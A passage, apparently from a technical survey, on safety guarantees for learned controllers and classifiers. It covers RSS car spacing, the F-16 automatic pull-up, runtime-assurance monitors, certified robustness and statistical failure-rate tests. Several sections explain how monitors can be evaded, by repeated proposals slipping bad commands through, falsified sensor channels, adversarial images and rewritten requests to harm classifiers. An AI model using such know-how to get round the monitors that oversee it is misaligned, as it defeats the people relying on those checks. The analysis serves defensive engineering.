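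Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 metres per second, or 108 kilometres per hour. The response time is 0.5 seconds, and a, b and B are 2, 4 and 8 metres per second squared. During the response time, the rear car covers 15.25 metres and speeds up to 31 metres per second. It then needs 31²/8, or about 120.1 metres, to stop. The front car stops in 30²/16, or about 56.3 metres. The rear car therefore has to start at least 79.1 metres behind.

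Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved that a car following this rule never hits the one in front, as long as the assumptions hold and the front car does not reverse. If the gap falls below the minimum, the rear car may take up to ρ to respond and must then brake at b or harder until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. Each episode ends without a collision and returns the car to a safe state, so the same argument covers the next one. The minimum gap works like the edge of an invariant set, and the learned component can control the car without restriction while the gap stays above it.

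The rule also extends to several cars without checking every combination of them. The car calculates a separate limit on its acceleration for each other car and applies the lowest. This works only because Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues chose rules that cannot conflict. If cars also had to speed up when someone approached fast from behind, a car could be required to accelerate and brake at the same time.

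*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) describes a computer-checked proof that RSS avoids collisions along the direction of travel. The researchers used KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine software decisions with continuous motion. They also used a proof-preserving translation to turn their model into code, so they could compare it with simulated driving.

### How hard will the car in front brake?

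If the car in front can brake at 10 metres per second squared instead of 8, it stops in 45 metres and the safe distance rises from about 79 metres to 90.4. In the worst case the rule allows for, a car that kept only the shorter distance would hit the stationary car in front at about 9.5 metres per second, or 34 kilometres per hour. The calculation of the 79 metres would still be correct, but the front car would be outside the operating domain.

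The rear car cannot measure how hard the car in front can brake. Its designers could remove the assumption by setting B to infinity, which means treating every car ahead as if it were already stationary. The safe distance would then be about 135 metres, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues thought that traffic could not flow normally under such a rule. Human drivers don't allow for the most extreme behaviour either. The law expects them to take reasonable care, and RSS turns one interpretation of that duty into numbers.

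Nuclear regulators made a similar choice when they separated credible accidents from incredible ones. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted regulators to set the numbers, with different values for wet or icy roads, because those numbers determine what every driver may assume about other drivers.

IEEE 2846, a 2022 standard from the engineering association IEEE, identifies the assumptions about other road users' behaviour that a safety model for automated driving has to consider, including how hard a vehicle ahead may brake, but it doesn't set their values. Two manufacturers could therefore both follow the standard and arrive at 79 and 90 metres for the same situation.

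### The F-16's automatic pull-up

In May 2016 a student pilot fainted above Arizona while turning an F-16 fighter at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor shouted at him over the radio to recover, and at about the third call the aircraft rolled its wings level and pulled up by itself, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

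The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) had saved him. The US Air Force began using it on F-16s in late 2014. The system continually predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it began to recover immediately, and compares that path with a digital map of the terrain. If the path, with a safety buffer, meets the ground, the system takes control. The fallback is a single manoeuvre, a roll to wings level and a 5 g pull-up, which engineers could verify in advance. Pilots learn to recover the same way, and Hobbs and colleagues report that this familiarity made pilots think well of the system.

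The system's designers ranked preventing collisions third, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot's work. For example, the system must not take over during landing or refuelling in the air, and the pilot can interrupt a recovery or turn the system off. This ranking proved critical to the system's acceptance. One pilot told researchers that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off.

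The designers therefore needed to know when a pull-up counts as a nuisance. They defined zero time available as the moment when a recovery would just scrape the ground. In a 1995 study, pilots dived towards the ground at different angles and speeds, pulled up when they felt they had to, and rated their anxiety. From the results, the designers decided that a recovery was not a nuisance if it began with less than 1.5 seconds available, since an alert pilot would already have acted by then. Pilots who fly low can choose a mode with smaller safety buffers, which gives less protection.

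Test pilots trusted Auto GCAS more when they knew it was 98% reliable. An alert pilot normally avoids the ground without help, so if the system misses a dive, the pilot is usually no worse off than without it. If a learned controller flew with nobody supervising it, the system would be the only protection against a crash, and 98% reliability would be poor.

### A standard for unmanned aircraft

ASTM F3269 was ASTM International's first standard for runtime assurance in unmanned aircraft. The original version was based on the Simplex architecture, but a later one allows other designs, such as monitors that adjust commands. Hobbs and colleagues saw this as a near-term way to certify aircraft whose main controller cannot meet the usual verification requirements.

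The standard also describes systems with several fallbacks, such as separate ones for avoiding the ground, other aircraft and forbidden airspace. Engineers can verify each fallback separately, but two may still conflict when both are needed. For example, a descent that avoids another aircraft may lead into a hillside. A combined system can look for a manoeuvre that satisfies every limit, but it costs more and takes longer to develop. Another design deals with the most urgent danger first, so it may have to enter forbidden airspace to avoid the ground.

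### When the fallback cannot help

Runtime assurance requires a safe state that the machine can reach. A car can usually stop, but a fixed-wing aircraft has to keep flying, so its fallback needs somewhere to circle and enough fuel. In Bak and Tran's analysis, a slow aircraft could not escape a fast intruder. It may already have been outside the safe envelope when the intruder came within range, in which case no fallback could have saved it. Some harms, such as those a piece of text can cause, have no physical state variable, so there is no obvious envelope in which to keep the system.

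The machine must also respond as the engineers' model predicts. If ice or damage makes an aircraft climb more slowly, a recovery that the monitor accepts may be too weak. Engineers can allow for some of this variation by requiring the fallback to succeed for every response within a given range, but widening the range shrinks the safe envelope.

Delay also shrinks the safe envelope. In the example of the two cars, increasing the response time from half a second to one second raises the safe distance from 79 metres to about 103. The response time includes measuring the gap, running the monitor and applying the brakes, so engineers must bound the software's running time before they can calculate the distance. In *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems*, Adhikary and Dey (2026) criticised existing methods of designing fallbacks for not considering a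 real-time deadline for the correction.

### When the monitor cannot see the danger

All the calculations so far assume that the monitor receives the true state. The designers of Auto GCAS recognized that if the navigation equipment gave the wrong orientation, a "pull-up" could roll the aircraft upside down and fly it into the ground. They added checks on the supporting equipment, and the system may not act if a check detects a failure.

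The problem is worse when a learned model estimates the state, as when a car identifies objects in camera images. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, proposed a Simplex layer for vehicles and drones that use large general-purpose models. They want those models to convert sensor data into an explicit description of objects and their positions, which a monitor can check against rules. They acknowledged that perception errors carry over into this description.

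In a preprint of September 2026, *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues), researchers calculated how much such uncertainty must cost. Suppose that changing lanes is safe if the next lane is empty and unsafe if a motorcycle is hidden there. Let A be the largest probability with which the monitor approves the lane change when the motorcycle is present, and R the largest with which it refuses when the lane is empty. Let δ measure how well the available readings distinguish the two situations, from 0 if they look identical to 1 if they can always be told apart. Then

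A + R + δ ≥ 1.

If the situations look identical and the monitor may approve the dangerous lane change at most 1% of the time, it must refuse the safe one at least 99% of the time. With δ = 0.2, the minimum is still 79%. More computing power cannot improve on this, because the readings don't contain enough information to tell the situations apart. The car can still drive safely by staying in its lane, which is acceptable in both situations, or by handing over to the fallback.

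An attacker may also falsify the readings. Al-Eryani studied this for mobile phone networks in which a learned controller balances the load between radio cells using reports from the phones. He considered a monitor that intervenes only when the state leaves a set region. If an attacker controls up to q measurement channels, this monitor can guarantee safety only if the quantity that matters for safety can still be worked out after removing any 2q channels. For example, if one thermometer may be false, three measuring the same temperature are enough because the two correct ones agree, but with only two, nobody can tell which is wrong.

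In the linear model he used, this requirement is both necessary and sufficient when the honest measurements contain no noise. With noise, the guarantee also depends on how often the monitor wrongly rules out the true state.

Al-Eryani found two ways to make the requirement easier to meet. First, the monitor needs to reconstruct only what determines safety, not the whole state. In a simulated network of six cells, defining safety by total load instead of the load on every cell raised the number of false channels the monitor could tolerate from one to three. Second, engineers can add measurements that phones cannot falsify. With three such counters in the right places, the monitor could tolerate all six other channels being false at once.

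Even when these conditions fail, a monitor can preserve safety by switching to the fallback whenever any state consistent with the readings is too close to the edge of the safe envelope. But an attacker can then force the network onto its fallback at will and deprive it of the learned controller's benefit.

### Replacing the learned controller without repeating the proof

Runtime assurance is appealing largely because it should let developers retrain a controller without repeating the safety argument. Wan and colleagues showed that one common way of checking commands does not allow this.

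Suppose a monitor tests each proposed command and has a 5% chance of approving a bad one, and a new controller can propose another command after each rejection. If the controller proposes ten bad commands and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.95^10, or 40%. With fifty bad commands, it is 92%. Many planners routinely generate several options and use the first one that passes, so this can happen even when the controller isn't trying to defeat the monitor.

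The monitor can avoid this by calculating the whole set of commands it will accept before it considers any proposal. Engineers then bound the probability that the set contains even one bad command. If it contains none, the controller can propose as many commands as it likes without getting a bad one through. Wan and colleagues bounded the probability that the system ever breaks its safety limits during a run as follows:

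P(violation) ≤ Γ + Σε_t + η

The monitor uses a region of states that should contain the true state, and Γ is the probability that the true state is ever outside it. For each decision t, ε_t is the probability that the monitor accepts a command that would be unsafe in at least one state in that region. The last term, η, is the remaining risk from errors in the verification of the fallback or in the model of the machine.

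Small errors in the monitor add up quickly. Suppose Γ is one in 10,000, η is one in 100,000, and each of 1,000 decisions has an ε of one in a million. The bound is then about 0.11%, and the 1,000 decisions account for about 90% of it. If the monitor instead uses a fixed calculation guaranteed to accept only commands that are safe throughout the region, every ε_t is zero and the bound falls to 0.011%.

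This bound survives the replacement of the learned controller, even in the middle of a run, if all of the following are true:

- Every command from the controller passes through the monitor, and the monitor never relaxes its checks because the controller reports that it is confident.
- The limit on the probability of accepting a bad command applies to the whole accepted set, whichever controller is making the proposals.
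- The limit on errors in the estimated state also holds for every controller.
- The fallback works whenever the monitor may call on it, with a remaining risk that doesn't depend on the controller.
- Developers leave the state estimator, the monitor and the fallback unchanged.

The requirement about estimated states is easy to overlook because a perception system's error rate can change even when nobody changes the system. Suppose engineers measured how often a car's perception system was wrong while an old controller was driving. A new controller might follow other cars more closely or take different roads, and if perception fails more often in those conditions, the old error rate would no longer apply.

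A limit on the probability of carrying out a command that the monitor should have rejected holds for every controller if and only if the whole set of accepted commands is sound. Wan and colleagues did not claim that soundness is necessary for safety itself, since a command without a safety proof may still be harmless.

Developers still have to test how well the new controller does its job, because the monitor would reject more commands from a poor one and the machine would spend more time under the fallback. Hobbs and colleagues intended runtime assurance to increase confidence in a system's safety, not to remove the need for some confidence in the main controller.

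## Image classifiers: guarantees within a distance of a known input

A car's safety monitor often relies on an image classifier, a neural network that assigns labels such as "pedestrian" to images, to identify what is on the road. To prove that the classifier labels every image of a pedestrian correctly, engineers would need a specification of which arrays of pixel values show a pedestrian, and nobody can write one. The requirements for ACAS Xu were inequalities on distances, angles and speeds, but no usable set of inequalities on pixel brightness separates pedestrians from lampposts. Anyone who could write the full rule could use it as the classifier instead of training a network.

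Researchers therefore prove something weaker. They take an image that a person has already labelled and require the network to give the same label to every image within a set distance of it:

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ whose distance from x is at most ε

Here f is the classifier, x is the known image and ε is the radius of the operating domain, a small region around x. The requirement makes sense if a tiny change to the pixels cannot turn an image of a pedestrian into an image of something else.

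Many networks fail even this modest requirement. An adversarial example is an image that someone has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that the network gives it a different label. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) notes that such changes take little computation to find but rarely occur by chance unless they are large. Tests with random disturbances will therefore usually miss them.

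### Two ways to measure distance

Suppose that every pixel value lies between 0 and 1, in steps of 1/255. If δ_i is the change to the i-th value, the two most common distances are

L∞ = the largest |δ_i|

L2 = √(δ_1² + δ_2² + … )

An L∞ limit of 8/255 lets every value change by up to eight shades at once. An L2 limit restricts the total change. With an L2 radius of 1, an attacker could change one value by 255 shades, 100 values by 25 or 1,000 values by 8. An attacker who spread the change evenly over all 150,528 values in a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels would move each by less than one shade.

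An L∞ limit gives each input its own range, so engineers can use the interval bounds and branch-and-bound search that worked for ACAS Xu. The exact versions of these methods do not scale to large image classifiers, and researchers have developed two other approaches, mostly for L2.

### Randomised smoothing, step by step

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, avoided analysing the network's interior at all. They improved a technique that builds a new, "smoothed" classifier from an existing one:

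1. Make many copies of the image and add Gaussian noise, which follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, to every pixel value in each copy.
2. Run the network on 100 copies and take the most common label as the candidate.
3. Run it on 100,000 new copies, count how often it gives the candidate label, and calculate a lower limit p on the probability of that label.
4. If p is above one half, return the label with a certified radius R = σΦ⁻¹(p). Otherwise, return no answer.

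Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a fraction p of the area to its left. For p = 0.99 it is about 2.33, so with σ = 0.5 the radius is about 1.16.

The formula works because changing the image shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies, and the shifted cloud still overlaps the old one. Cohen and colleagues asked which network, among all those that give the label with probability p, would lose it fastest after the shift. They proved that it is one with a flat boundary directly across the direction of the shift. Even for that network, a change of length |δ| leaves the label with a probability of

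Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − |δ|/σ).

In the example, a change of length 1 leaves the label with a probability of Φ(2.33 − 2), or about 63%, so it keeps its majority. At a length of 1.16, the probability falls to 50%.

The proof assumes nothing about the network, which can have any size or design. If engineers know only the probabilities of the labels, they cannot guarantee a larger radius.

The noise is far larger than the changes it protects against. With σ = 0.5, it moves a 224-by-224 colour image by an L2 distance of about 194, over 160 times the certified radius. Smoothing reduces accuracy because the network has to recognise objects through this noise.

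### Why the guarantee holds only with a stated confidence

Engineers can't calculate the exact probability p of a label under noise for a large network, so they estimate it from a sample. Cohen and colleagues set the permitted error at 0.001, so for any one image the procedure has at most a 0.1% chance of returning a radius that is too large. Engineers who certify 10,000 images should allow for about ten false certificates.

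Engineers draw the noise themselves, so they can make the samples independent and know their distribution, both of which are hard to do in ordinary statistical testing. A valid certificate also covers every image within the radius, including the one an attacker would choose.

The number of samples limits the radius. If all n copies receive the same label, the formula for a run of passed tests gives p = 0.001^(1/n). For 100,000 copies this is about 0.99993, and R is about 3.8σ. Even a classifier that gave every possible image the same label could not get a larger certified radius from that sample.

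The certificate applies to the smoothed classifier, so the system must also classify noisy copies of each image in operation. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs with 1,000 labels, a prediction using 100 copies took 0.15 seconds, and the classifier abstained on 12% of images. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1%. An attacker can still make the classifier abstain often by moving an image almost to the edge of its certified radius.

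### Limiting how fast the scores can change

The second approach needs no sampling. In the toy example of the controller, the force never changed by more than 1 newton per unit of sensor reading, and this limit turned six tests into a bound. Mathematicians call such a limit a Lipschitz constant. A classifier calculates a score for each label and chooses the highest. If the constant is L and the winning score leads the next by m, the label cannot change within an L2 distance of

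R = m / (L√2).

The factor √2 allows for the winning score to fall while the next one rises.

Engineers can bound L by multiplying the constants of the network's layers, but for an ordinary network the product is usually far too large to be useful. Researchers instead build every layer with a constant of at most 1, so the product is also at most 1. A large lead does not guarantee a stable classification unless there is a limit on how fast the lead can shrink. When Brau and colleagues compared two networks on one image, the ordinary network's lead of 10.2 disappeared within a distance of about 0.07, while the network with limited layers had a certified radius of about 0.24.

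This certificate takes one run of the network and involves no chance, but programming errors can still make it false. A common way to calculate a layer's constant approaches the true value from below. If the program stops early, L is too small and the radius too large, which is the same mistake as treating an observed maximum as a bound. Brau and colleagues report that Tobler, Syeda and Murray found exploitable errors in one published certifier. In one demonstration, the certifier certified a model on 98.42% of a test set of handwritten digits at a radius of 1.58, although adversarial examples existed within that distance.

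### The cost in accuracy and computation

Researchers report certified accuracy, the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly and certifies to a stated radius. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues reached 49% on ImageNet at a radius of 0.5. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, raised this to 71% by first removing the noise with a diffusion model, a network trained to generate images by removing noise. They used an existing diffusion model and classifier without retraining either.

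The noise-removing model's errors can give the classifier images unlike those it was trained on. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025) trains the classifier on especially damaging errors of this kind and reports higher certified accuracy on ImageNet and two other test sets. For the approach without sampling, *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) builds networks with up to two billion parameters and beats the previous best result on ImageNet at a radius of 1 by eight percentage points.

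In *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) tested Carlini and colleagues' method on ImageNet with a fixed noise level of σ = 0.5. The table gives their results alongside others for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, a collection of small images, each with one of ten labels.

| Work | Test set | Method | L2 radius | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | ImageNet | Smoothing | 0.5 | 67% | 49% |
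| Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | ImageNet | Smoothing | 1.0 | 57% | 37% |
| Sun and colleagues, 2025 | ImageNet | Smoothing | 0.5 | 74.4% | 64.4% |
| Sun and colleagues, 2025 | ImageNet | Smoothing | 1.0 | 74.4% | 52.4% |
| Hu and colleagues, 2026 | ImageNet | Lipschitz | 0.14 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| Hu and colleagues, 2026 | ImageNet | Lipschitz | 1.0 | 41.0% | 22.4% |
| Hu and colleagues, 2026 | CIFAR-10 | Lipschitz | 0.14 | 92.7% | 81.7% |
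| Hu and colleagues, 2026 | CIFAR-10 | Lipschitz | 0.42 | 92.7% | 55.8% |

At a radius of 1 on ImageNet, smoothing certifies more than twice as many images as the Lipschitz method. Some of that gap may come from the powerful pretrained models that smoothing can use.

Smoothing also lowers accuracy on unaltered images. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) gives 88.6% as the ordinary accuracy of BEiT, a classifier often used in this work. The table shows 74.4% for a smoothed BEiT classifier when no radius is required.

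More noise allows larger radii but reduces accuracy at small ones. On CIFAR-10, Sun and colleagues measured this for three fixed noise levels:

| Noise σ | Correct at radius 0 | Certified at 0.5 | Certified at 1.0 | Certified at 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 86.6% | 57.0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 73.5% | 49.5% | 28.6% | 11.2% |
| 1.0 | 48.0% | 32.2% | 19.3% | 10.3% |

The first row has zeros because the number of samples limits the radius. Sun and colleagues used 10,000, which caps the radius at about 3.2σ, or 0.8 at the lowest noise level.

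They then used a second smoothed network to choose the noise level for each image. The guarantee covers only the distance within which neither the label nor the chosen noise level changes, so the system uses the smaller of the two radii and adds the two error probabilities. On ImageNet, this certified 17.0% of images at a radius of 2, where a fixed noise level of σ = 0.5 certified none. But the fixed noise level did slightly better at each smaller radius they reported.

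Certification by smoothing is slow. In 2019 it took 15 seconds for a CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds for an ImageNet image. Sun and colleagues needed about 14 seconds for a CIFAR-10 image with standard smoothing and 23 with their own method, on a newer graphics card and with a tenth as many noisy copies of the image. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports certification nearly ten times faster, using a linear approximation of the network near the image. A radius calculated this way is sound only if the calculation also bounds the approximation's error.

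### What the certificate leaves out

A certificate shows that a label is stable, not that it is correct. If the classifier confidently mistakes a pedestrian for a lamppost, it can certify "lamppost" for every nearby image. Certified accuracy excludes these errors because researchers know the right labels of their test images, but a car on the road has no such labels. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give the extreme case of a classifier that ignores the image and always returns one label with probability 0.75. With σ = 0.5, it would certify every image to a radius of about 0.34.

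An image that someone has already altered can also receive a certificate. Cullen and colleagues add that an attacker who can read the certificates learns where not to search for changes that alter the label, and they recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model.

The same problem arises with unfamiliar objects. If a classifier has no label for an overturned lorry, it may give the image some other label and certify that label. Certified accuracy is an average over the test images, so a high figure doesn't show how often this will happen in use.

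Many ordinary changes also lie far outside the radius. Suppose an image contains one sharp vertical edge, 224 pixels high, between black and white. Moving the edge sideways by one pixel changes 672 colour values from 0 to 1, an L2 distance of about 26. A person would hardly notice this change, but it is far beyond a radius of 1. Rotating the camera slightly can have a similar effect. *Science of Safe AI* criticises much of this research for using artificial limits on pixel changes when the practical dangers include rain, fog and objects that people have altered.

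### Certifying rotations and other changes

Cohen and colleagues suspected that other kinds of noise would give guarantees for other sets of changes, and researchers have since extended smoothing to other distances. Hu and colleagues cite a 2025 method for certifying multi-sensor systems against "semantic attacks", which change the content of a scene in a meaningful way.

Rotation could be a simple case of such an extension because it has only one parameter, the angle. The smoothing theorem applies to any function, so engineers can treat the label as a function of the angle and add random rotations instead of pixel noise. With a standard deviation of 10 degrees and p = 0.99, the label would stay the same for any rotation up to about 23 degrees.

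But a computer has to fit a rotated image back onto a square grid of pixels, so rotating an image twice by 5 degrees gives slightly different pixels from rotating it once by 10 degrees. The theorem assumes the two results are identical, so a sound certificate must also bound the difference.

Fog is harder because engineers first need a formula for how it changes an image. If the formula has a single parameter for density, they can prove that the label stays the same over a range of densities, but the proof covers only fog that changes images as the formula describes. No one has a formula for everything that might appear on a road.

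### Text and large language models

For text, researchers measure distance in edits instead of pixel changes. The Levenshtein distance between two texts is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other. Brau and colleagues describe text classifiers that Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025) built with a limited Lipschitz constant for a version of this distance. Running the classifier once on a text gives a number of edits within which its label cannot change. The operating domain is every text within that many edits of the original, including texts that make no sense.

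These domains start small but grow quickly as more edits are allowed. With an alphabet of 26 letters and a space, about 5,300 other texts are within one edit of a 100-character text, and engineers could run the classifier on all of them. Within two edits, there are up to about 14 million.

One edit can also reverse the meaning of a sentence, such as changing "The bridge is now safe" to "The bridge is not safe". A classifier judging whether the bridge is safe should change its answer, so a certificate for one edit would guarantee an error. For images, researchers can choose a radius too small to change what a person sees, but for text even the smallest radius may be too large. A rewording can change most of the characters and keep the meaning, so it falls outside the certificate even though the label should stay the same.

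Large language models are harder still to certify because they are transformers, which use attention to combine information from different parts of a text. Standard attention has no Lipschitz constant, meaning there is no limit on how much its output can change relative to a change in its input, because the input also determines the weights that the layer applies to it. Researchers have designed replacements, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of the best image networks.

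A language model also writes open-ended text instead of choosing a label. Two different answers may both be acceptable, so requiring the output to stay the same would be pointless. Engineers could certify a separate classifier that labels requests or answers as harmful or harmless, but they would still need to decide what counts as harmful. And a user trying to evade the classifier can write a new request instead of editing an old one.

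### The case for a narrow guarantee

Defenders of certification reply that even a narrow guarantee rules out a definite class of failures. Without such guarantees, researchers have repeatedly proposed defences that worked against known attacks and failed against later ones. Cullen and colleagues, though critical of how researchers present certificates, describe this cycle. Training on adversarial examples stopped attacks that changed an image in one step, so attackers used several steps. Researchers responded with defensive distillation, another training method, which attackers also defeated.

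A sound certificate rules out any successful attack within its radius, including attacks that nobody has invented yet. To succeed, an attacker has to make a larger change, which may take more effort and be easier to notice.

The certificate guarantees that the label will not change if an attacker can alter a digital image only within the certified distance. It gives no such guarantee against someone who puts a sticker on a road sign, because the sticker can change the image by more than that distance. For example, a sticker that covers 20 by 20 pixels and changes each colour value by half its range moves the image by an L2 distance of about 17.

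## Automatic braking: an upper limit on the failure rate, from tests

In a car with automatic emergency braking, a neural network examines camera images and triggers the brakes when it detects a pedestrian. A certificate for an image classifier covers a small region around one photograph, but the authority that approves the car needs to know how often the braking will fail on the road. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposed a statistical test to set an upper limit on this failure rate. The test needs only the network's outputs, so it works for networks of any size and developers can keep the weights secret.

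Levy and Perl wrote that the test computes a "definitive, auditable upper bound" on the true failure rate. If the result is only an estimate, an authority could approve a car whose failure rate is much higher than the certified bound.

### The authority sets the limit and the test decides

Under the proposal, the authority first chooses an acceptable failure probability and an operating domain, meaning the variations in the input, such as noise or glare, that the network must handle. The developer then runs the test, and the system passes if the calculated bound on its failure probability is no higher than the authority's limit. Levy and Perl compare the acceptable probability to a speed limit, which society sets knowing that some accidents will still happen. They argue that laws such as the European Union's AI Act require evidence that high-risk systems are safe but don't set a numerical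 limit on acceptable risk.

Their case study is a braking system with aviation's limit of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour. They divide this limit among the conditions that could make the network fail:

P_total ≈ Σ ω_i × P(failure | condition i) ≤ 10⁻⁹

The weight ω_i is the share of driving time in which condition i occurs. Levy and Perl list glare, scratches on the lens, and electronic noise from an ageing sensor. The noise is always present, so its weight is 1. Suppose glare affects 1% of driving time and scratches affect 0.1%. The network could fail 4 × 10⁻⁸ times per hour in glare, 10⁻⁷ with a scratched lens, and 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ from noise, and the weighted total would be 10⁻⁹ failures per hour.

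Those figures are illustrative, because the case study gives no weights, number of test images or measured failure rate. Levy and Perl call the study a structured proof of concept and leave validation on a real braking system to future work. It shows what a certificate would look like, but it is not evidence that any braking system could qualify for one. The sum also omits any condition nobody listed, such as snow on the lens, just as a nuclear plant's design-basis accidents omit accidents nobody thought of.

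### How RoMA estimates a failure rate

The test uses a method called RoMA, short for Robustness Measurement and Assessment, which Levy and Katz (2021), in *RoMA*, developed for image classifiers. It estimates how often random changes to one correctly classified image will make the network give a wrong label with high confidence:

1. Make many copies of the image and change the pixels of each at random, within a set distance.
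2. Run the network on each copy and record the highest confidence it gives to any wrong label.
3. Check whether these scores follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. If they don't, transform them and check again. If they still don't, stop without a result.
4. Calculate the mean and standard deviation of the scores, and read off the share of the bell curve that lies above a chosen confidence threshold.

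In one example, Levy and Katz made 10,000 copies of an image and set the threshold at 0.6. The scores had a mean of 0.499 and a standard deviation of about 0.059. The threshold was therefore about 1.7 standard deviations above the mean, and about 4% of a bell curve lies above that.

This result depends heavily on what counts as a failure. A wrong label with confidence above 50% ranks above every other label, so the network must have misclassified about half of the copies. RoMA counted only the 4% or so above the threshold as failures, because Levy and Katz expect a safety-critical system to warn its operator when its confidence is low. Emergency braking leaves no time to consult the driver, so certifying it would require counting the less confident mistakes too.

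The scores are usually not normal to begin with. Levy and Katz tested a network on the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, and only 1,282 of the images gave normal scores. For the rest, RoMA applies the Box-Cox transformation, which replaces each score x with

(x^λ − 1)/λ, or ln x if λ = 0.

A program finds the λ that makes the transformed scores look most like a bell curve. For one image it found 0.534, which put the threshold 3.71 standard deviations above the mean. A bell curve has about one value in 10,000 beyond that point.

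The transformation doesn't always work. RoMA produced a result for about 90% of images in one experiment and in 82% of runs in another that varied the size of the changes. Levy and Katz's averages therefore leave out the images without a result. Among the rest, the estimated failure rate ranged from 0.61% for trucks to 2.89% for cats. So Levy and Katz suggested that engineers could set a different limit for each category, with a stricter one for stop signs than for parking signs.

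### From one image to a whole category

A braking certificate has to cover pedestrians in general. Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz (2023), in *gRoMA*, extended the method by drawing a sample of images from one category, running RoMA on each and averaging the results. They then used Hoeffding's inequality to limit the error that comes from having only a sample. If n independent values all lie between a and b, the probability that their average exceeds the true average by t or more is at most

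exp(−2nt²/(b − a)²).

The inequality holds for a distribution of any shape, as long as every value lies between a and b. A RoMA score is a probability, so it lies between 0 and 1. Levy and colleagues used 100 images per category and allowed an error of 5 percentage points. With so few images, the formula guarantees only that the chance of a larger error is at most exp(−0.5), or 61%, which is almost worthless.

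They reported much smaller probabilities, below 0.16% even for the worst category, by setting a and b five standard deviations either side of the mean. This assumes that the scores were normally distributed, which is the kind of assumption Hoeffding's inequality is meant to avoid. If they had set a and b to 0 and 1, they would have needed about 600 images for 95% confidence in the same margin.

Even 600 images would limit only the sampling error. If RoMA underestimates the failure rate on every image, the average will be too low. The method also skips images that the network misclassifies before they are altered. The network in this experiment misclassified 6.3% of unaltered test images, and none of those mistakes lowered its score. Levy and Perl's braking test likewise starts from correctly classified images, so it would not count a pedestrian the network misses in a clear picture.

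Hoeffding's inequality is also a poor tool for very rare failures. Levy and Perl say that it lets developers calculate in advance how many samples they need to certify a rate of 10⁻⁹ with 99% confidence. For values between 0 and 1, a margin of 10⁻⁹ requires about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ images, which would take about 73,000 years to test at a million images a second. The formula for tests without failures requires only 4.6 billion images for the same claim.

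### Does the result deserve the name "upper bound"?

RoMA gives an estimate of the failure rate, not a statistical bound, which would have to hold with a stated confidence. It calculates one number from the fitted bell curve and adds no margin for error. If 1,000 altered copies produce no failure, the formula for tests without failure supports an upper limit of about 0.3% with 95% confidence, and any smaller figure depends on the assumed shape of the curve.

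Levy and Katz argue that the result is sound because the check in step 3 stops the method from treating non-normal distributions as normal. The check uses the Anderson-Darling test, which gives extra weight to the extremes of the sample. But a sample of 1,000 contains almost no information about one-in-a-million events.

Suppose the threshold is six standard deviations above the mean, where a bell curve has about one value in a billion. Suppose also that one alteration in 100,000 hides the pedestrian completely. There is a 99% chance that 1,000 copies include no such alteration. The scores would then look normal and RoMA would report a failure rate of about 10⁻⁹, although the true rate is at least 10,000 times higher. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the sampling could miss a narrow region of failures, which could lead to the certification of an unsafe system.

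Engineers who estimate rare overruns in flight software also extrapolate, but they can use extreme value theory to choose which family of curves to fit, if its conditions hold. No comparable theorem shows that a network's confidence in wrong labels must follow a bell curve, before or after a transformation.

The main evidence for RoMA's accuracy comes from Levy, Ashrov and Katz (2025), in *Towards Robust LLMs*. They compared it with Exact Count, an algorithm that divides the input range into ever smaller pieces until it can classify each as safe or unsafe. Exact Count finished on six small artificial networks:

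| Network | True failure rate | RoMA's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2_20 | 20.88% | 20.76% |
| 2_56 | 55.44% | 54.44% |
| 2_68 | 68.20% | 67.94% |
| 5_09 | 10.60% | 9.64% |
| 5_50 | 50.33% | 50.48% |
| 5_95 | 95.35% | 95.41% |

All six estimates were within one percentage point of the true rate. That is good for an estimate, but four of them were below the true rate, which an upper bound should rarely be. The comparison is also weak evidence about braking, because the safest of these networks failed on more than a tenth of its inputs, and an error of one percentage point is ten million times the limit of 10⁻⁹.

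Levy and Perl cite this comparison as support for using RoMA in mission-critical systems. They describe the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks as small enough for exact counting, but Exact Count timed out after 24 hours on all five that Levy and colleagues tried. RoMA took 10 to 16 minutes on each and estimated that the networks broke the second ACAS Xu requirement on 0.8% to 2.8% of inputs, but the accuracy of those estimates is unknown.

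The assumption of normality fails clearly for typing errors. Levy and colleagues replaced single characters in sentences and had two versions of a language model judge whether each altered sentence was positive or negative. The confidence scores were not normal even after the transformation, but the estimates were still close. In a sample, 94.44% of altered sentences kept their label, compared with 94.61% when the researchers tried every possible replacement. Failures were common here too, at more than one in twenty.

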